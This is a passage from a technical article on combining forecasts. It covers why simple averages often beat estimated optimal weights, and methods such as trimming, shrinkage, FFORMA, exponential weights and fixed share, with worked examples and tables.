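The left side is the relative gain from knowing the optimal weights, and the right side is the approximate loss from estimating them. The right side contains m − 1 because the weights add up to one, so the last weight follows from the others.

For A and B, the gain is (0.9925 − 0.968)/0.968, or 2.5 percent. The loss from estimating the weights is 1/T, where T is the number of past forecasts, so the forecaster needs about 40 past forecasts, or ten years of quarterly data, to break even.

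The rule doesn't contain the correlation between the models' errors, although that correlation affects how precisely the forecaster can estimate the weight. For A and B, the estimated weight has a variance of 0.968/(0.45T), and a mistake in the weight raises the combined forecast's mean squared error by 0.45 times the square of the mistake. The average increase is therefore 0.968/T, because the 0.45 cancels. When two models are very similar, their weights are harder to estimate, but a wrong weight also does less harm.

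Estimating k free weights raises expected MSE by somewhat more than the fraction k/T when the record is short. For normally distributed errors, the fraction is k/(T − k − 1). The table uses this formula for the expected MSE of A and B. The figures for inverse-MSE weights are approximate.

| Past forecasts | Estimated optimal weights | Inverse-MSE weights | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.089 | 0.988 | 0.993 |
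| 20 | 1.022 | 0.986 | 0.993 |
| 40 | 0.993 | 0.985 | 0.993 |
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.984 | 0.993 |
| 325 | 0.971 | 0.984 | 0.993 |

After ten forecasts, the estimated optimal weights do nearly 10 percent worse than the simple average. Inverse-MSE weights already do slightly better than the average by then, and they beat the estimated optimal weights until the record reaches about 60 forecasts. Estimation error is therefore a strong reason to avoid estimated optimal weights, but only a weak reason to avoid performance weights that stay close to equal. The problem with those weights is their small gain, which is less than 1 percent for A and B.

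Estimating weights for more models requires a longer record of past forecasts. With 40 past forecasts, estimating the weights reduces accuracy by about 2.5 percent for two models, 10 percent for five and 22.5 percent for ten.

### Are the possible gains really small?

Elliott pointed out in 2011 that estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the optimal weights are only slightly better than equal ones. If the optimal weights could halve the MSE, even a rough estimate of them would beat the simple average. Elliott and Liao therefore examined both real and simulated forecasters.

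For the real forecasters, they used predictions of US output from the Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1968 and 2019. They found 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had all made predictions for more than 40 of the same periods. Estimated weights necessarily had the lower MSE within the training sample, but the simple average had the lower MSE out of sample in about half of the groups.

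A result of about half is closer to a tie than to a win for averaging. It is also weaker evidence than 6,648 separate tests would be, because the groups overlap. Just 35 forecasters can form 6,545 groups of three, and many groups cover the same recessions.

Paired forecasters in the survey had similar error variances and positively correlated errors, which suggests that this pattern is realistic. It remained when Elliott and Liao tried to remove the shock that nobody could have predicted, using an autoregression as a stand-in for the best possible forecast. This method probably overstates the correlation between the forecasters' own mistakes, since they all know things about the economy that an autoregression leaves out.

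Elliott and Liao then drew random sets of correlations for pools of forecasts with these features. Their calculations assume the following:

- The forecasts are unbiased.
- The error variances and correlations stay constant over time.
- All the forecasts have the same error variance.
- The forecasters' own mistakes have no negative correlations.
- No forecast has a negative optimal weight.

With seven forecasts and 100 past outcomes, the loss from estimating the weights is 6 percent, and nearly all the possible gains were smaller than that. With 200 past outcomes, which take 50 years to collect if the data are quarterly, the loss falls to 3 percent, but about 90 percent of the gains were still smaller.

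The last assumption is crucial. The table gives the average MSEs from their simulations with seven forecasts, where the unpredictable shock and each forecaster's own mistake both have a variance of 1. The estimated weights come from 100 past outcomes.

| Weights | No negative optimal weights | Negative optimal weights allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, if known | 1.404 | 1.313 |
| Optimal, estimated | 1.495 | 1.398 |
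| Equal | 1.427 | 1.469 |

When negative optimal weights are allowed, the estimated weights do about 5 percent better than the simple average instead of about 5 percent worse. Such weights are plausible in practice, since Radchenko and colleagues found that slightly negative weights often improved combinations of forecasts from the European survey. Elliott and Liao's theory therefore fits pools of similar forecasters whose optimal weights are all positive, but it doesn't show that most real pools are like this.

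Their result for large pools doesn't need that assumption. If no shared influence dominates the forecasters' own mistakes, the simple average and the optimal combination approach the same MSE as the pool grows. Adding forecasts therefore means estimating more weights for a smaller possible gain. Under their restrictions, the largest gains come from dropping some forecasts and averaging the rest, so they propose a method for choosing which forecasts to keep.

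### Why do tests find so few differences?

Even when estimated weights are better, a study may fail to show it. Frazier, Covey and colleagues argue in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) that standard accuracy tests can hardly distinguish between two combinations of the same models.

Estimated weights often lose to equal ones because halving a weight's distance from the optimum cuts the loss in MSE to a quarter. Frazier and colleagues prove that the standard test needs a record about 16 times as long to detect a gap half as large, while most statistical tests would need one only four times as long. If the gap is too small for the length of the record, the test almost never reports a difference, even though its nominal false-alarm rate is 5 percent.

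They checked this with simulations like those of Smith and Wallis, fitting the models and weights on the first half of each sample and testing them on the second half. In one setting, where the optimal weights were 0.25 and 0.75, the test rejected equal weights less than half the time at every sample size under 1,000 observations.

In another experiment, the optimal weights were only slightly unequal. With 5,000 observations, the standard test for squared error detected the disadvantage of equal weights about 1 percent of the time. Frazier and colleagues' version, which corrects for how forecasters build combinations, detected it about 65 percent of the time.

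Low power explains why so few studies find estimated weights significantly better. We still need estimation error to explain why the simple average often has the lower MSE, because a test's power doesn't affect the MSEs.

Forecasters usually fit each model separately and then estimate the weights with the models held fixed. As a remedy, Frazier and colleagues propose fitting the models and weights together, which can produce models that are worse individually but complement each other better. In large samples, this one-step method does at least as well as any two-step combination, including the simple average.

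They tried it on daily returns of the S&P 500 share index, using two models of how volatility changes. They compared forecasts by their average log score, where the log score is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Higher scores are better.

| Combination | Average log score |
|---|---|
| Equal weights, models fitted separately | 3.3481 |
| Estimated weights, models fitted separately | 3.3459 |
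| Models and weights fitted together | 3.3596 |

The one-step combination was significantly better than both of the others. It gave the actual returns about 1.2 percent more probability density, on geometric average, than equal weights did.

This remedy changes the problem, however, because a forecaster who fits everything together is in effect building one larger model, much as some of Newbold and Granger's critics recommended in 1974. Fitting everything together is impossible when the forecasts come from people or from agencies that don't share their models, and its large-sample guarantee may not hold in short economic records.

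### Matching the best model or improving on it

Estimated weights can also lose because the weighting method doesn't suit the pool of models. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two situations. In combining for adaptation, one model is already about as good as any combination could be, but the forecaster doesn't know which, so the sensible aim is to match that model. In combining for improvement, the models use different information or have different flaws, so a combination can beat them all.

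The second aim costs more. Yuhong Yang, one of the paper's co-authors, showed in 2004 how the unavoidable cost grows with the number of models, m, when the forecaster wants a guarantee that holds even in the worst case. To match the best model, the cost is proportional to

log(m)/T

To match the best combination, when T is larger than m², it is proportional to

m log(1 + T/m)/T

The formulas leave out constants, so they show how fast the losses grow but not how large they are. With 1,000 past forecasts, going from 10 models to 20 raises the first loss by about 30 percent and the second by about 70 percent.

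Qian and colleagues simulated both situations. In the first, one model used the correct predictor and the other forecast the past average. Regression weights lost to equal ones when the predictor's signal was weak compared with the noise. The AFTER method, which shifts weight towards the model with the best record, did better than the simple average or almost matched it.

In the second situation, each model used one of two unrelated predictors. AFTER lost to the simple average because it is designed to match a single model, and here both models had something to add. Regression beat the simple average when the signal was strong but lost when it was weak. A researcher who picked the wrong method could therefore find that the simple average won in either situation.

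Forecasters rarely know which situation they are in. Qian and colleagues suggest combining the forecasts by simple average, by regression and by AFTER, then using AFTER to combine the three results. They tested this on pools of 13 or 14 forecasters from the US survey from 1968 to 1990, filling in missing forecasts by regression. The table gives each method's MSE relative to the simple average's, averaged over forecasts one to four quarters ahead.

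| Method | Price index | Output growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression weights | 1.88 | 1.64 | 1.79 |
| Inverse-MSE weights | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| AFTER | 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| AFTER applied to the three combinations | 0.90 | 1.01 | 0.98 |

The two-level method did well for all three variables but didn't beat the simple average for output growth. The distinction between the two situations explains AFTER's uneven results better than it explains why regression was far behind for every variable.

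Estimation error can explain much of that failure. The regression estimated about 14 weights from 22 quarters of data at the start and 88 at the end. With independent, normally distributed errors, estimating the weights would raise the MSE by roughly 50 percent on average compared with knowing the optimal ones. The actual MSEs were 64 to 88 percent above the simple average's. The rest could come from changing conditions, errors that persist between quarters or the filled-in forecasts, and the results don't separate these causes.

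Screening may also favour the simple average. Forecasters usually drop poor models before combining the rest, and the remaining models tend to deserve similar weights. Qian and colleagues simulated this with 20 candidate models. In one setting, regression's MSE was 15 percent above the simple average's when they kept 80 percent of the models, but less than 2 percent above when they kept only the best tenth. AFTER's advantage over the simple average shrank from about 5 percent to almost nothing. When a study starts with a carefully chosen pool, part of the simple average's success is due to the earlier screening.

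Qian and colleagues also suspect publication bias. Researchers may emphasise the simple average when it does surprisingly well and say little about it otherwise, which would exaggerate the puzzle. Researchers promoting new weighting methods have the opposite incentive, so the net effect on the literature is unclear.

### What if the best weights keep changing?

The break-even calculation assumes that the models' error variances and correlations stay the same. If they change, a longer record may only give a more precise estimate of weights that no longer apply.

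Suppose A and B swap roles, so that A's errors now have a standard deviation of 1.1 and B's have one of 1.0. A forecaster who keeps the old optimal weight of 0.73 on A gets an MSE of 1.066, while the simple average still has an MSE of 0.9925. If there is a one-in-four chance of such a swap before the next forecast, the old optimal weights have no expected advantage over equal ones, even if they were estimated from an unlimited record.

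A longer training sample should help if the problem is estimation error, but older data can do harm if the best weights are changing. Qian and colleagues simulated a series whose behaviour changed after 50 and 100 observations, and combined six autoregressions to forecast it. The table gives each method's MSE relative to the simple average's.

| Data used for the weights | Regression | Inverse MSE | AFTER |
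|---|---|---|---|
| All past data | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| Last 40 observations | 1.06 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Last 20 observations | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

With all the past data, every method did worse than the simple average. With only recent observations, inverse-MSE weights and AFTER went from slightly worse than the average to slightly better, but regression became much worse, although its figure of 1.64 is imprecise (standard error 0.42). The shorter record removed outdated information but left too little data to estimate regression's six weights.

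Instability fits some evidence that estimation error doesn't, such as the changes in the ranking of the US inflation models that Hansen and colleagues studied. But it can't be the whole explanation, because estimated weights also lose to equal ones in simulations where nothing changes.

The results of the M4 competition fit the estimation-error explanation better. The second-place entry learned its weights from many thousands of series, which greatly reduced estimation error, and it beat the benchmark average, although much of its lead may have come from a better pool of models.

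Persistent errors are another partial explanation. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* estimates the persistence together with the weights. In the US survey, this correction made optimal-weight combinations competitive where they had previously done poorly. The correction also often improved the simple average, for which correcting by about half the last error is a good starting point.

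## When do unequal weights or a smaller set of models win?

Unequal weights tend to win when the models differ a lot in accuracy or when the forecaster has plenty of data to estimate each weight. A smaller set of models tends to win when the pool contains some very poor models or many nearly identical ones. Many pools are less clear-cut, and for these forecasters can use methods that draw on the models' past records without estimating a full set of optimal weights.

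### Dropping the worst models

Trimming can also mean dropping the models with the worst past records, instead of the extreme forecasts on each occasion, and averaging the rest.

An average can tolerate fairly weak models. Suppose all the models miss the same unpredictable shock, but their own mistakes are independent. If the average already contains k models whose own mistakes each have variance v, adding a model whose mistakes have variance u lowers the MSE when

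(kv + u)/(k + 1)² < v/k

which simplifies to u < (2 + 1/k)v. For a second model, this is the factor of three that Hendry and Clements found. In a large pool the limit falls to about twice the variance of the others.

Including a model beyond the limit does little harm unless it is very poor. If nine models each have an error variance of 1, of which 0.8 comes from the shared shock, their average has an MSE of 0.822. Adding a tenth model with an error standard deviation of 1.5 raises the MSE only to 0.833, while one with a standard deviation of 3 would raise it to 0.900. Dropping too many models can do as much harm. If all ten models are equally good and the forecaster keeps only the two with the best records, the MSE rises from 0.82 to 0.90.

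Researchers have used very different cut-offs for dropping models. According to *Combining Professional Forecasts*, a student thesis, Aiolfi and Favero had good results in 2005 after dropping as many as 80 percent of the models. Wang and colleagues describe a 2019 rule by Nikolaos Kourentzes and colleagues that drops models whose accuracy is sharply worse, using the boxplot test for outliers rather than a fixed percentage. On four varied datasets, averaging the remaining models was more accurate than choosing one model or combining them all.

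### Twenty versions of one model

Dropping near-duplicate models can improve a simple average, even if they are as accurate as the others. Suppose five developers each have a model with an error variance of 1, and the errors of any two developers' models have a correlation of 0.5. If each developer submits one forecast, the simple average has an MSE of 0.60. If one of them submits twenty near-identical versions, that developer accounts for 20 of the 24 forecasts, and the MSE rises to 0.85, which is worse than the 0.75 from averaging just two developers' models.

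If 20 of 24 equally accurate forecasts come from versions of one model, inverse-MSE weights would not help, because they would weight all 24 equally. The optimal weights would divide one model's share among the 20 versions, but these weights are very hard to estimate by regression because the versions' forecasts are almost the same. It is simpler to average the versions first and then give each developer equal weight. This requires no past outcomes, but it does require knowing where the forecasts come from, which can be hard to establish when developers share code, as climate modellers do.

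If the models' origins are unknown, the forecaster can look for models with similar errors. Wang and colleagues describe a 2020 procedure by Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler that screens out models that do worse than a simple benchmark, and then pairs with highly correlated errors. The second screen needs care, because a shock that every model misses also makes errors highly correlated. If two models are near copies, their forecasts will hardly differ, and the forecaster can check this before the outcomes are known.

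### Choosing a subset to average

Elliott and Liao propose searching for the best group of forecasts and then giving its members equal weights:

1. For every group of two or more forecasts, including the whole pool, calculate what its simple average would have been on each past occasion.
2. Calculate each group's past MSE.
3. Use the average of the group with the lowest past MSE.

With seven forecasts, there are 120 groups to compare. The method doesn't estimate any correlations, but it can still choose the wrong group by chance.

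The idea comes from the case where, under the restrictions, the full average performs worst relative to the optimal weights. In that case, the optimal weights are equal for the forecasts with uncorrelated errors and zero for the rest, which are nearly copies of one another.

The table shows the MSEs from their simulations of this case with seven forecasts. The unpredictable shock and each forecaster's own mistakes have a variance of 1, and the weights or the subset are based on 100 past outcomes.

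| Forecasts in the best combination | Best weights, if known | Chosen subset | Estimated weights | Full average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.53 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.38 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.28 | 1.26 |
| 6 | 1.17 | 1.23 | 1.24 | 1.18 |

When only two of the seven forecasts belong in the combination, the other five get five-sevenths of the weight in the full average. Dropping them could lower the MSE by more than 0.2, while mistakes in choosing the subset add only 0.03. When six forecasts belong, dropping the seventh could lower the MSE by less than 0.02, but mistakes in the choice add about 0.07, so the full average is more accurate.

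These simulations suit averaging a subset of the models, because the best combination in them is always such an average. In Elliott and Liao's simulations with random correlations, averaging a subset did slightly worse than the full average but better than estimated weights when no optimal weight was negative. When optimal weights could be negative, it did about as well as the full average and clearly worse than estimated weights, because it can set a weight to zero but not make it negative.

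### Moving weights towards equality

Shrinkage keeps every model but moves the estimated weights part of the way towards equal ones:

weight = s × 1/m + (1 − s) × estimated weight

Here s ranges from 0, which gives the estimated weights, to 1, which gives the simple average.

Suppose first that a forecaster combining models A and B knows the optimal weight on A, 0.73, but moves only halfway to it from 0.50, to 0.62. The MSE is then 0.974, compared with 0.9925 for equal weights and 0.968 for the optimal ones. This achieves three-quarters of the possible reduction in MSE, because halving the distance to the optimal weight cuts the excess MSE to a quarter.

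If the weight is an estimate, shrinkage also halves its random variation, which cuts the loss from that variation by three quarters. The table gives the expected MSEs for A and B, assuming independent, normally distributed errors. The simple average has an MSE of 0.993 throughout.

| Past forecasts | Estimated weights | Halfway to equal | Best amount of shrinkage | Best s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.089 | 1.004 | 0.988 | 0.83 |
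| 40 | 0.993 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.29 |

After 40 forecasts, estimated weights do as well as equal weights, and a halfway mixture of the two beats both by a little over 1 percent. The best mixture depends on how far the optimal weights are from equal, which the forecaster doesn't know, but the halfway mixture comes close to the best result with 40 or 100 forecasts.

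In 1990, Francis Diebold and Peter Pauly used Bayesian statistics to develop an early method for shrinking regression weights towards equal weights. The forecaster starts from the belief that each of the m models should probably have a weight near 1/m, and states how strong that belief is. The method then uses the past forecasts to move the weights towards the regression estimates, and moves them further when the record is longer.

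Diebold and Shin (2018), in *Machine Learning for Regularized Survey Forecast Combination*, get a similar effect with penalised regressions. To the sum of squared past errors, a penalised regression adds a charge for certain kinds of weights, multiplied by a number that sets its strength. They compare several penalties:

| Method | What the penalty adds up | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | Absolute sizes of the weights | Some become zero, the rest shrink towards zero |
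| Egalitarian ridge | Squared distances from 1/m | All move towards 1/m |
| Egalitarian lasso | Absolute distances from 1/m | Some become exactly 1/m, the rest move towards it |

The lasso can drop poor forecasts, but it also shrinks the weights of the good ones towards zero. The egalitarian methods shrink weights towards equality instead, but they tend to keep every forecast. Diebold and Shin's partially egalitarian lasso therefore uses the lasso to choose k forecasts, then shrinks their weights towards 1/k.

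They tested it on the European Central Bank's survey, where Genre and colleagues had found little that reliably beat the average. They used growth forecasts from the 23 economists who had responded most often, with outcomes from late 2000 to the end of 2016. The new method kept about three economists at a time and had an RMSE of 1.40, compared with 1.50 for the simple average. Shrinkage without selection did no better than the average, and selection with the ordinary lasso did slightly worse, at 1.52. The best version took a simple average of the selected economists' forecasts.

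This comparison favors the new method because Diebold and Shin set the strength of the penalties using the same outcomes on which they measured accuracy. Even so, the difference from the simple average was not significant (p = 0.15), with only 65 quarters of data. They then developed ways to average subsets of the forecasts directly, with no penalty to set, and report that these also beat the simple average.

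### Learning weights from thousands of series

A retailer with thousands of sales series can use their features to learn weights, as well as to choose a single model for each product. The best-known method for doing this comes from Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *FFORMA*. It took second place in the M4 competition, and works as follows:

1. Hold back the last part of each series in a large collection.
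2. Describe the earlier part of each series by 42 features, such as the strength of its trend, the strength of its seasonal pattern and the correlation between successive values.
3. Fit nine standard forecasting methods to the earlier part and measure their errors on the part held back.
4. Train one machine-learning model on all the series to turn the features into nine weights.
5. For a new series, calculate its features, make the nine forecasts and combine them with the weights that the model gives.

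The machine-learning model is a set of decision trees, each fitted to reduce the loss left by the earlier ones. For every series, the trees produce a score for each method. According to *M4 methodology*, the developers' notes, the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. Each weight is exp(score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all the methods. If there were three methods with scores of 1, 0 and 0, the weights would be 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21.

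The training looks for the weights that minimise

sum over all series n and methods i of wᵢ(Fₙ) × Lₙᵢ

where, in the notation of *Forecasting large collections of time series* (2023), Fₙ is the list of features of series n and Lₙᵢ is the loss of method i on that series. This sum uses each method's separate loss, so it doesn't reward a combination whose errors cancel. Wang and colleagues describe a later version, by Yanfei Kang and colleagues, that replaces the features with measures of how much the methods' forecasts differ. Its accuracy was comparable to that of the best M4 entries.

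Learning across series provides much more data for estimating each weight. Under Elliott and Liao's rule, estimating optimal weights for nine methods from 40 past outcomes of one series would raise the MSE by about 20 percent. Doing this separately for all 100,000 M4 series would require 800,000 free weights. FFORMA instead uses a single set of trees for the whole collection. The trees also contain many constants, but training can use up to 900,000 measured losses, nine for each series.

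The method assumes that series with similar features need similar weights, so it is of little use for a single inflation series unless the forecaster can find many others that behave the same way. The forecaster can use simulated series instead, but the weights will be useful only if the simulations resemble the real data. The nine methods must also suit the task. *An Accurate and Fully-Automated Ensemble Model for Weekly Time Series Forecasting* (2020) keeps the procedure but replaces them with methods designed for weekly data.

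A method that succeeds in one competition may not succeed elsewhere. *A study on Ensemble Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) compared many ways of combining forecasts on data from several sources. Wang and colleagues report that the best method varied by source, and that simple averages improved accuracy more, on average, than complex methods did.

### Starting from the average and correcting it

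In October 2025, Saerom Lee and Tae-Hwy Lee published a method for pools with many forecasts, in a paper that shares the title *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* with the one by Frazier and colleagues. They treat the simple average as the factor common to all the forecasts and look for useful information in each forecast's distance from it:

combined forecast = average + β₁(f₁ − average) + … + βₘ(fₘ − average)

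The β values come from regressing the average's past errors on the forecasts' distances from the average. For example, if forecasts based on new building permits were above the average whenever the average was too low, their β would be positive. The most successful version starts from the simple average. At each of up to 3,000 steps, it finds the distance that best explains the remaining error and adds a thousandth of the estimated correction.

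Lee and Lee tested this on five monthly US series, with 119 single-predictor forecasts for each. They used 480 months of data to estimate the β values and tested the forecasts on the ten years to December 2019. The table shows this version's MSE divided by the simple average's, so figures below 1 are improvements.

| Series | 1 month ahead | 2 months ahead | 3 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
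| Consumer prices | 0.88 | 0.93 | 1.01 |
| Consumption price index | 0.87 | 0.93 | 1.01 |
| Industrial production | 0.99 | 1.09 | 0.96 |
| Unemployment | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The improvements one month ahead were significant for both price indexes and for unemployment, but most of the gains had faded by three months. Ordinary regression weights, with no penalty or early stopping, did much worse than the average for every series, with MSEs 18 to 106 percent higher one month ahead.

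Lee and Lee also tried adding further factors shared by many of the forecasts, but this did not improve accuracy. Without those factors, their method is a rearranged version of Diebold and Shin's egalitarian lasso, and the two gave similar results. They deliberately kept the 119 forecasts simple, so their average may be easier to beat than an average of carefully built models. The test stops before the pandemic, and few forecasters have 40 years of monthly forecasts to estimate weights from.

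### A diagnostic for equal weighting

In *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (July 2026), Feng, Huang and colleagues propose a way to tell whether equal weights suit a pool. They start from Elliott's condition for equal weights to be optimal, that every row of the error covariance matrix has the same sum, though they present the condition as new.

Feng and colleagues check how nearly real forecasts meet this condition by comparing the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the strongest pattern of shared error, with the sum of all the matrix's entries divided by m. When the two are close, the strongest pattern is one in which all the models miss by similar amounts. They take this as a sign that equal weights are nearly optimal.

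But the two numbers can be close even when equal weights are a poor choice. For A and B they are 1.991 and 1.985. If the correlation between A's and B's errors rises from 0.8 to 0.95, they become 2.155 and 2.150, which are even closer, yet the simple average's MSE is then 9 percent above the optimum. A shock that every model misses brings the two numbers together without changing the optimal weights, so a forecaster should not rely on this comparison alone.

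Their weighting method is more useful because it tests the weights on later data. They estimate optimal weights from one period, then use the next period to find the amount of shrinkage that would have given the lowest MSE. They applied it to forecasts of how much more US shares returned than Treasury bills, using 13 predictors and outcomes from 2007 to August 2019. The table shows the percentage by which each method's MSE was below that of a forecast of the historical average return. Negative figures mean a higher MSE. The ranges cover eight ways of dividing the earlier data.

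| Months ahead | Estimated optimal weights | Equal weights | Shrinkage chosen on later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 to −18 | −0.3 | 0.8 to 5.4 |
| 3 | −26 to −22 | 3.0 | 1.9 to 3.8 |
| 6 | −2 to 2 | 7.7 | −28 to 15 |
| 12 | 40 to 42 | 17 | 15 to 32 |
| 24 | 66 to 67 | 35 | 29 to 43 |

For forecasts one month ahead, shrinkage beat both estimated and equal weights in every version, though its median improvement over the historical average was only about 1 percent. At six months, the results depended heavily on how Feng and colleagues divided the data. At 12 and 24 months, the estimated optimal weights won by a wide margin, but these results rest on little independent evidence because fewer than 13 years of outcomes contain only six separate 24-month periods. When Feng and colleagues extended the test to the end of 2024, shrinkage still did best at one month, but accuracy was generally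 lower.

### Conditions that favour unequal weights

Under the break-even rule, better weights have to improve accuracy by more than the error in estimating them reduces it. In the next table, A's error standard deviation stays at 1.0 and the correlation at 0.8, while B gets progressively worse. The last column gives the number of past forecasts after which estimated weights can be expected to beat equal ones.

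| B's standard deviation | Optimal weight on A | MSE of simple average | MSE with optimal weights | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.73 | 0.993 | 0.968 | about 40 |
| 1.2 | 0.92 | 1.090 | 0.997 | 13 |
| 1.5 | 1.24 | 1.413 | 0.953 | 5 |

A small increase in B's errors therefore greatly changes how much data is needed. When B's standard deviation is 1.2, dropping B gives an MSE of 1.00, almost as low as with the optimal weights. A forecaster who is confident that A is better can therefore drop B and get nearly all of the gain without estimating a weight.

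Every extra model adds a weight to estimate. In large pools, unequal weights therefore beat equal weights mainly when the forecaster can reduce the number of weights by grouping related models or learning from many series.

Finally, the differences in accuracy between the models have to last. A forecaster has more reason to expect this if the better model includes something important that the others lack, such as a variable known to affect the outcome, than if it only has a better record.

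## What should a forecaster do when conditions change or a much better model arrives?

When conditions change, a forecaster can base the weights more on recent errors, but the weights then rest on less data and become less precise. When a much better model arrives, equal weighting makes poor use of it. In a pool of eleven models, for example, the new model gets only 9 percent of the weight. Giving it much more weight too early is risky because its early accuracy may be luck.

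### Using only recent errors

With a rolling window, the forecaster calculates weights from a fixed number of recent errors and drops the oldest whenever a new one arrives. Discounting keeps every error but reduces the influence of old ones:

discounted MSE = (e₁² + δe₂² + δ²e₃² + …)/(1 + δ + δ² + …)

Here e₁ is the latest error, e₂ the one before it, and δ a number between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues trace weights of this kind to Stock and Watson's 2004 study. With δ at 0.95, an error from 14 periods ago counts about half as much as the latest one, and the discounted MSE is about as precise as an ordinary average of 39 errors. With δ at 0.9, it is about as precise as an average of 19 errors.

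Recent data are more relevant, but using only recent data leaves fewer observations for estimating the weights. The loss from estimating optimal weights is roughly (m − 1)/T for m models and T observations, so with a window of 20 quarters it is 5 percent for two models and 45 percent for ten. Keeping longer records doesn't reduce this loss, because the window stays at 20 quarters.

Suppose again that A and B swap roles. The table gives the approximate expected MSE of estimated optimal weights after the swap. The simple average has an MSE of 0.99 throughout.

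| Forecasts since the swap | Window of 20 | Window of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 0.98 |

The short window does better than the long one only from about 8 to 33 forecasts after the swap, and even then it does worse than the simple average. The long window takes about 60 forecasts to catch up with the simple average.

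With a window of 20 forecasts, a combination using inverse-MSE weights has an MSE of 0.99 in stable conditions and only about 1.01 just after a swap. But a very short window makes even these weights erratic. If the window contains one forecast and A missed by 1.0 and B by 0.1, B gets 99 percent of the weight.

### Weights that change after every forecast

Machine-learning researchers have studied a related problem, called prediction with expert advice, in which the forecaster doesn't know which model will be best and assumes nothing about how the outcomes arise. An "expert" can be a model or a person. The best-known method, exponential weights (also called Hedge), works as follows:

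1. Give every model the same starting weight, or larger ones to models that seem more promising.
2. Combine the forecasts using the current weights.
3. When the outcome is known, calculate each model's loss.
4. Multiply each model's weight by exp(−η × loss), where η, the learning rate, sets how strongly the weights react.
5. Divide the weights by their total so that they add up to one, and return to step 2.

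Suppose three models, P, Q and R, forecast the share of the sky that clouds will cover, and the forecaster uses squared error with η = 2. In the first round, P forecasts 0.6, Q 0.9 and R 0.2, and the outcome is 0.8. Their losses are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.36, so the forecaster multiplies their weights by 0.92, 0.98 and 0.49. Dividing by the total gives new weights of 0.39, 0.41 and 0.20.

| Round | Outcome | Forecasts of P, Q, R | Weights used | Combined forecast | Squared error |
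|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.39, 0.41, 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.059 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.46, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.021 |

After the third round, the weights are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.19. P has the lowest total loss, 0.06. The combination's total loss is 0.134, slightly more than the 0.122 the simple average would have had.

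### What the guarantee covers

Regret is the combination's total loss minus the total loss of the model that turned out to be best. For convex losses between 0 and 1, *MetaCURL* (2024) gives the standard upper limit on regret after T rounds:

ln(m)/η + ηT/8

A higher learning rate reduces the first term, because the weights move to the best model sooner, but increases the second, because they react more to chance. Setting η to √(8 ln(m)/T) balances the two and gives a limit of √((T/2) ln m). With ten models, this limit averages about 0.11 per forecast over 100 rounds and 0.034 over 1,000.

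That choice requires knowing T in advance. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (Chernov, 2010) shows that a learning rate that falls over time removes this requirement but raises the limit by 41 percent, to √(T ln m).

The limit is much tighter for squared error. A result in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (Mourtada and Maillard, 2017) implies that, if all forecasts and outcomes lie between 0 and 1, a learning rate of 0.5 keeps total regret below 2 ln m, however many rounds there are. With ten models, the limit is 4.6, which averages 0.046 per forecast over 100 rounds and 0.0046 over 1,000.

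These limits hold for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent chooses to make the forecaster look bad. Follow the leader, the rule of always using the model with the lowest total loss so far, has no such guarantee. If two models take turns being right, a forecaster using this rule can keep choosing the one that is about to be wrong.

But the guarantee can be too loose to be useful. If the outcomes and the forecasts from A and B all lay within a range of 10 units, total regret could reach 139. The guarantee alone would ensure that the combination did better than B, the worse model, only after about 660 forecasts. In practice, exponential weights usually do better than their worst case.

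The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the combination will beat the simple average, because it compares the combination only with individual models. With A and B, exponential weights eventually put nearly all the weight on A and reach an MSE of about 1.00, while the simple average has an MSE of 0.9925. In Qian and colleagues' terms, the method combines for adaptation, not for improvement.

A forecaster can add the simple average to the pool as if it were another model. The combination is then guaranteed to come close to the simple average too, though it may still do slightly worse. With ten models, adding the average changes ln 10 to ln 11, which raises the general limit by only 2 percent.

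### When the best model changes

*Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) points out that regret against one fixed model means little if no single model stays good. Exponential weights can also be very slow to respond when conditions change. Suppose one of two models beats the other by a fixed amount in each of 50 rounds, and then their positions reverse. The second model needs 50 rounds to regain half the total weight, because the method counts all past losses equally.

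Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth's fixed-share method, from the 1990s, adds one step. After each exponential update, every model gives up a fraction α of its weight, and the forecaster divides the total equally among all m models:

new weight = (1 − α) × updated weight + α/m

This is the ordinary method when α = 0, and the weights are always equal when α = 1. If α is 0.02 and there are two models, neither weight can fall below 0.01. In the example above, if η times the difference in loss is 1 in each round, the second model gets more than half the weight after four rounds instead of 50.

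Fixed share is designed to do nearly as well as someone who knew when the best model would change and which model to use in each period. With ten models, 100 rounds and three changes, there are more than a billion possible plans for which model to use in each round. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) explains that fixed share is equivalent to exponential weighting over all these plans, yet the forecaster needs to store only ten weights.

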